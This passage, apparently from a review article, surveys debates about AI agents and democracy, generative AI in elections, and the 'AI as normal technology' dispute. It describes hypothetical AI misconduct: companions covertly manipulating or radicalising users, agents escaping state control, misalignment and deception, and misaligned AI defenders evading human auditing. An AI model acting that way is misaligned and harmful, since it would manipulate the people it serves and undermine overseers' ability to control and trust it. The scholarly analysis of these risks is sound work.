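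Feng and colleagues add that an agent's autonomy is partly its developers' choice. Without changing the agent's abilities, developers can make its user an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, with the agent's autonomy rising at each level. An agent that can buy insurance unaided might still have to ask for approval. Limited role-autonomy could therefore reflect a company's caution as well as a technical weakness, and the company could later drop that caution.

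### Four existing pressures

The first pressure Lazar and Cuéllar thought agents might worsen is economic. Voters whose lives are getting worse have less reason to protect the status quo, which makes leaders who attack democratic institutions more attractive. Agents could add to this by replacing many office jobs. Lazar and Cuéllar's main precedent is the movement of American manufacturing to China after China joined the World Trade Organization. Employment took more than a decade to recover, and the resulting disaffection helped create support for authoritarian politics. The comparison supports their point that even temporary job losses can have lasting political effects, but they acknowledged that cultural conflict also played a part. They expected agents to benefit ordinary users too little to make up for a lost career.

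Corporate power is another pressure. Lazar and Cuéllar wrote that if agents could do a significant share of paid work, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta could "easily double or triple their revenues". The five companies had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024, while Americans earn more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries. Doubling that revenue from American wages alone would take about 16% of US pay, and tripling it would take about 33%.

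These figures show that even a modest share of the market for labour would transform the biggest companies, but they are not a forecast. An employer would have little reason to replace a worker with an agent that costs the same, and competition could push prices much lower. If the companies received only a quarter of the wages that agents replaced, agents would have to replace about 66% of US pay for the companies to double their revenue. The calculation also compares worldwide revenue with American wages, and leaves out AI companies such as OpenAI and any new work that agents might create. Lazar and Cuéllar offered it only as an indication of the stakes.

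Lazar and Cuéllar also worried about companies' control over users. A platform now sets the rules on its own site, but if someone reads, shops and communicates through an agent, the agent's provider could monitor and govern almost everything that person does online. Competition would reduce the danger if people could easily switch agents, but Lazar and Cuéllar doubted that a competitive market would last without deliberate support, because large technology companies have often bought their rivals.

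On public debate, they rejected some of the more dramatic charges against social media, including the idea that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica could manipulate voters at will. They thought social media had more clearly caused mistrust, as people came to see their opponents as dupes of an algorithm. AI agents could deepen that mistrust because, unlike simple bots, they can defend a false claim with arguments and sources. Many people might leave online debate altogether if they cannot tell whether they are talking to a person.

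The last pressure is autocratic legalism, in which elected leaders use legal means to take control of courts, the media and other checks on their power. Agents could help such leaders by searching many streams of surveillance data for dissidents and acting against those they find. Autocrats also support one another abroad, and could use agents to spread discord in other countries. Lazar and Cuéllar expected this to mostly continue existing tactics.

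### New threats

Lazar and Cuéllar thought agents might also automate some attacks on democratic freedoms that previously required human labour. Their first example was AI companions. They argued that advertising and other one-way messages have little effect on political views, but that people give more weight to the opinions of someone they trust and admire. A human manipulator needs a lot of time to build such a relationship, whereas a companion could do it at almost no cost. The manipulator might step in only at decisive moments, or leave everything to a companion posing as a person. Someone could also buy the company behind a companion that people knew was artificial, and secretly change the companion's purpose.

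This explains how "one-to-one radicalization" could work, which the call had mentioned but not explained. Early research shows that people become very attached to AI companions, but Lazar and Cuéllar acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well companions could manipulate them. A realistic experiment to find out might be extremely unethical.

Cyberattacks are another threat, because agents that write good code can also learn to break into computer systems, including those that run elections. Even if the technology helps defenders more than attackers overall, the many organisations that neglect security will remain easy targets. Lazar and Cuéllar admitted that a collapse of digital infrastructure would threaten any effective government, but argued that a democracy that can't carry out its citizens' decisions no longer governs itself.

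Agents could also help a leader concentrate power. Emergencies often give governments a reason to suspend freedoms, and agents might cause an emergency by helping a terrorist group develop weapons. A state might also lose control of agents it had built as weapons, or cite an AI arms race as a reason to restrict liberties. These cases are close to the subject of existential risk, but Lazar and Cuéllar are concerned with how a government might respond.

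They then considered a bureaucracy or army staffed by agents. A president's orders now pass through people who can object or refuse, but agents will carry out orders by default. Developers could give agents grounds for refusing, though this would also carry risks. The argument is somewhat at odds with the assumption of limited role-autonomy, because if people still have to direct the agents, some of those people can refuse. Even so, a leader would need the loyalty of far fewer people, which is itself a serious danger.

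### Agents that could serve democracy

Lazar and Cuéllar thought researchers were too inclined to look for harm, so they also proposed three ways agents might strengthen democracy. As "cognitive prosthetics", agents could help people act on their considered goals, for example by selecting online content to serve the user's interests instead of a platform's. As "shields", they could protect people from surveillance, cyberattacks and manipulative companions. As "advocates", they could help someone respond to an abusive lawsuit, or represent a community group that lacks the staff to take part in a public decision.

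These proposals depend on people having access to agents that are loyal to them. Lazar and Cuéllar were hopeful about this because many companies could train advanced models and the cost of running them was falling. But they had also predicted that a few companies would probably dominate the market. If that happens, citizens may have to rely on the same companies they need protection from. Opponents could also use the same tools, and Lazar and Cuéllar noted that advocates could help people bring abusive lawsuits as well as resist them.

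They also set limits on what citizens should delegate. When an agent speaks for an excluded minority, members of that minority do not experience taking part, and others do not experience including them. People may also change their views while working out a shared agenda. Collective decisions need procedures simple enough for the losers to understand and accept, so these decisions should not be left to opaque AI systems. Lazar and Cuéllar criticised "computational democracy" for treating politics as a problem of finding the position with the most support, an objection similar to Farrell and Han's concern about unstated assumptions.

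The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and others built to help small groups find common ground, shows where the line might fall between helping people deliberate and deciding for them. In each round, which takes about 15 minutes, participants first write down their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and presents the top drafts. The participants rank these themselves and criticise the winner, the system revises it, and they choose between the old and new versions. If participants did not make this final choice, the system would be making the kind of automated decision that Lazar and Cuéllar opposed.

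They did not consider any of these agents a substitute for strong institutions. They thought resilience depended on courts, parliaments, parties, public media and civic associations, and that repairing these was more urgent than "any technical fix". They also wanted immediate new legal limits on surveillance, and rules requiring companies to prove that their AI companions do not manipulate users or harm them psychologically.

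## Challenges to the framing in 2025 and 2026

The project's framing faces two objections. One is that AI may threaten democracy less than the organisers feared, and the other is that focusing on democracy may leave too little attention for catastrophes that would matter more. The organisers had invited the first objection by asking in the call whether the concerns were overblown. In July 2025, two months before Lazar and Cuéllar's essay on agents, the institute published a detailed argument that some of these concerns were overblown.

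### Generative AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), by Simon and Altay, reviewed the evidence on whether generative AI changes elections. Lazar and Glenn Bass had invited them to join the project. The paper sorted the common fears into six claims: that AI will produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, tailor it to each voter, change where people get their information, make people doubt what is real, and form relationships that give it influence over users. Simon and Altay compared these claims with decades of research on persuasion and with reports from the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote.

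AI-generated material made up a small share of the misinformation identified. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election, and 11 in the French and EU elections combined. In the United States, about 6% of the examples that the News Literacy Project collected involved AI. These counts exclude fakes that nobody recognised. Simon and Altay argued that if AI had swayed many voters, it would still have left traces, such as results that departed from the polls. That is reasonable for large effects, but polling errors often exceed the margin in a close race.

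Their explanation is that persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. More misinformation doesn't necessarily reach more people, because the few who consume a lot of it mostly go looking for it, and the internet already has more than they could read.

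Conversations with AI are a harder case for the sceptics, because experiments have found that talking to a language model can reduce belief in conspiracy theories and change attitudes to vaccines and climate policy. Simon and Altay replied that researchers had paid the participants to have these conversations, and that a campaign would struggle to get voters to have them. Early evidence also suggested that the models persuade mainly by supplying accurate facts.

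An AI companion wouldn't have the problem of getting people's attention. But Simon and Altay cited research on couples, which offers little evidence that people change their political views to match a partner's, and questioned why a companion would have more influence than a spouse. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they note, people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change. Most spouses also aren't making a sustained effort to change their partner's politics. Simon and Altay thought a hostile takeover of a major AI system unlikely because the companies have strong security. They could not rule out manipulation by the companies themselves, although they expected the public to notice and object.

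The review offers less evidence about agents than about deepfakes. Most American campaigns in 2024 used AI for small jobs such as drafting emails and managing events, according to one report, so those elections were not a test of what capable agents could do. All six claims also concern what voters read and believe, whereas the cyberattacks, mass surveillance and obedient bureaucracies that worried Lazar and Cuéllar could cause harm without changing anyone's beliefs.

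Simon and Altay considered the exclusion of voters, the intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists more serious than AI-generated content. AI agents might make some of these worse, for example if a party used them to file thousands of baseless challenges to voters' registrations. The review is therefore good evidence against treating AI misinformation as the main danger to elections. It also weakens the call's conjecture about radicalisation by companions, but it weakens the concern about institutions much less. Simon and Altay concluded only that the evidence ruled out strong, measurable effects on elections in broadly democratic countries, and they did not rule out subtler ones.

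### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The opposite objection is that a project on democratic freedoms leaves out the worst thing AI could do. The fullest defence against this objection within the series is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan, who had co-written the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton. The Knight Institute published the essay on 14 April 2025, three days after the symposium. Narayanan and Kapoor thank Lazar for comments during and after the project's workshop.

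Narayanan and Kapoor call even technologies as important as electricity and the internet "normal", because both changed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. They expect the same of AI and think governments should treat it accordingly.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Diffusion can stay slow even if invention is very fast, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, since owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

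Safety concerns also slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis detection tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor think experiences like this will keep institutions cautious wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

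In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat misuse separately because it doesn't depend on institutions adopting AI. They argue that developers cannot prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model often lacks the context to recognise harm. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords. They conclude that the main defences have to be "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attack would do its damage. These include email filters and secure browsers to stop phishing, and checks on who can buy dangerous materials to prevent biological attacks.

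They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They expect companies to discover dangerous behaviour in minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones, and they regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem.

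They mainly recommend resilience, which includes protecting the free press, setting up early warning systems, strengthening defences and making AI widely available to defenders. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that nonproliferation would leave a few companies in control and make everyone depend on the same few models.

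If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the organisers chose their subject well. On the "normal" view, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding matter far more than a machine takeover, because these risks arise when people use AI for their own ends. But the project does not depend on this view, since Lazar himself expected AI to change society faster than that view suggests.

### The critics' case

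Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, in which each system helps build a more capable successor. Most of their objections can be judged without accepting that forecast.

Alexander and his colleagues argued that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked instead at the most cautious institutions. Hospitals take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. That figure shows how many doctors used ChatGPT but not how much they relied on it, a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn with their figures on working hours.

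The better argument is that, for the worst outcomes, only adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces matters. An AI company needs no one's permission to use its latest model in research, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their analysis. The argument also applies to democratic freedoms, because slow adoption in hospitals and offices would do little to protect them if a leader could quickly staff the security services with AI agents.

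Alexander and his colleagues also questioned the idea that the need for real-world experience limits how fast AI can advance. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently current systems learn from data. Teenagers have already spent years learning how objects and people move, but the example still shows that the limit could shift if AI systems learned to do more with less experience.

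Their objection to relying on downstream defences is harder to answer. Email filters work because defenders know the filters aren't helping the attacker. An intelligence agency can't assume its staff are loyal, so it vets them as well as securing its computers. If the AI systems guarding a network were misaligned, giving defenders more AI would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that people will keep control by auditing and monitoring the systems. The two sides would then disagree about whether people can do that with systems much more capable than themselves.

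Alexander and his colleagues rejected the category of speculative risk altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor had used nuclear war as their example of a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of death from nuclear war differ by as much as a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the danger that AI might erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of how that would happen. In early 2020, many people treated a global pandemic as too uncertain to prepare for, which shows the harm in waiting until a risk is well established.

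Many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor support would help with misalignment, and they had not asked governments to ignore it. But they also cautiously favoured releasing more open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Anyone who thinks such a system is a serious possibility has good reason to object to that position.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* repeated several of these objections in 2026, with newer evidence. It accepted that institutions may adopt AI slowly but denied that this makes AI normal, since a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. It also described engineered diseases as the most concrete catastrophic risk, one that would require AI only to make such weapons easier to design and produce, not to act on its own.

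Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critic considered both predictions close to refuted. On forecasting, the critic cited results showing that language models had passed the median member of the public and might match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. On persuasion, the critic cited an experiment in which a model with personal information about its opponents usually beat human debaters. Neither result refutes the prediction as worded, because models that match the best forecasters do not outperform them, and a model can win a debate without getting anyone to act against their own interests. But the forecasting results suggest that the forecasting prediction may not hold for long.

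Another critic objected mainly to the word "normal" in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. Narayanan had described in an interview a fairly near future in which chief executives could defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. The critic thought a system capable of this would be close to artificial general intelligence. Such deference would also come close to the gradual handover of decisions that Lazar and Pascal had feared in 2024.

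The two camps agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. The AI Futures Project described Narayanan and Kapoor as "75% allies" and shared their support for transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In a later joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), the two camps agreed that AI will work mostly as a normal tool until strong general intelligence arrives, if it does. They also expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. They still disagree about how much freedom a society should give up now to guard against a danger that may never appear.

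### Thompson and "extraordinary" intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson took up that dispute in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson (2026) called the "normal" essay one of the best and wisest things written about AI and thought the economic evidence so far supported it. More than three years after ChatGPT launched, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages had risen even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed easy to automate.

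Thompson's doubts were about what AI might become. If AI learns to improve itself, its abilities could change faster than laws or governments can adapt, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage. He cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, that there was a 60% chance of this happening by 2028. Cars changed the world, Thompson wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also thought AI was unusual because it can gain dangerous new abilities that its developers did not expect. He concluded that AI is abnormal, and that this could justify the government stopping companies from selling products it considers too dangerous.

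He distinguishes AI's effects on jobs from its dangers, although the word "normal" covers both. AI can have ordinary effects on jobs and still create extraordinary dangers, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that last point when they replied later that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Glenn Bass gave them feedback on a draft, although this does not mean that she agreed with it. Thompson had not said exactly which interventions he wanted, so they proposed three marks of an "extraordinary" one:

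- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be. Kapoor and Narayanan considered voluntary testing before a model's release fairly mild. A licensing system that let the government decide which models companies could publish would need a much stronger justification.

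Kapoor and Narayanan also had a practical objection, beyond the one of principle. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and they estimated that widely available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. Governments trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to restrict more and more, from open models to the movement of researchers. They saw early signs of such control in Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and in rumours that AI companies would need licences. They recalled that the US government had restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released it. The government later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

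They preferred to strengthen defences, as programmers had done when automated tools began to find software flaws faster than any human could. Those programmers used the same tools to find and repair the flaws. Jackson made a similar case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND in July 2026. He argued that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, so a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it limits the damage.

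The difficulty with this approach is that it takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences. If dangerous abilities become widely available within months, many of those places will not be ready. A delay of a few months could then be worthwhile if governments use it to repair what they can. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that restrictions may help in the short run. They also admit that resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government has been bad at providing.

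Lazar and Cuéllar had worried that a leader might use an emergency caused by AI to suspend people's liberties. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that efforts to prevent such an emergency could also give the executive powers that no legislature has approved. Even people who take catastrophic risk seriously would need to explain who controls those powers and when they end.
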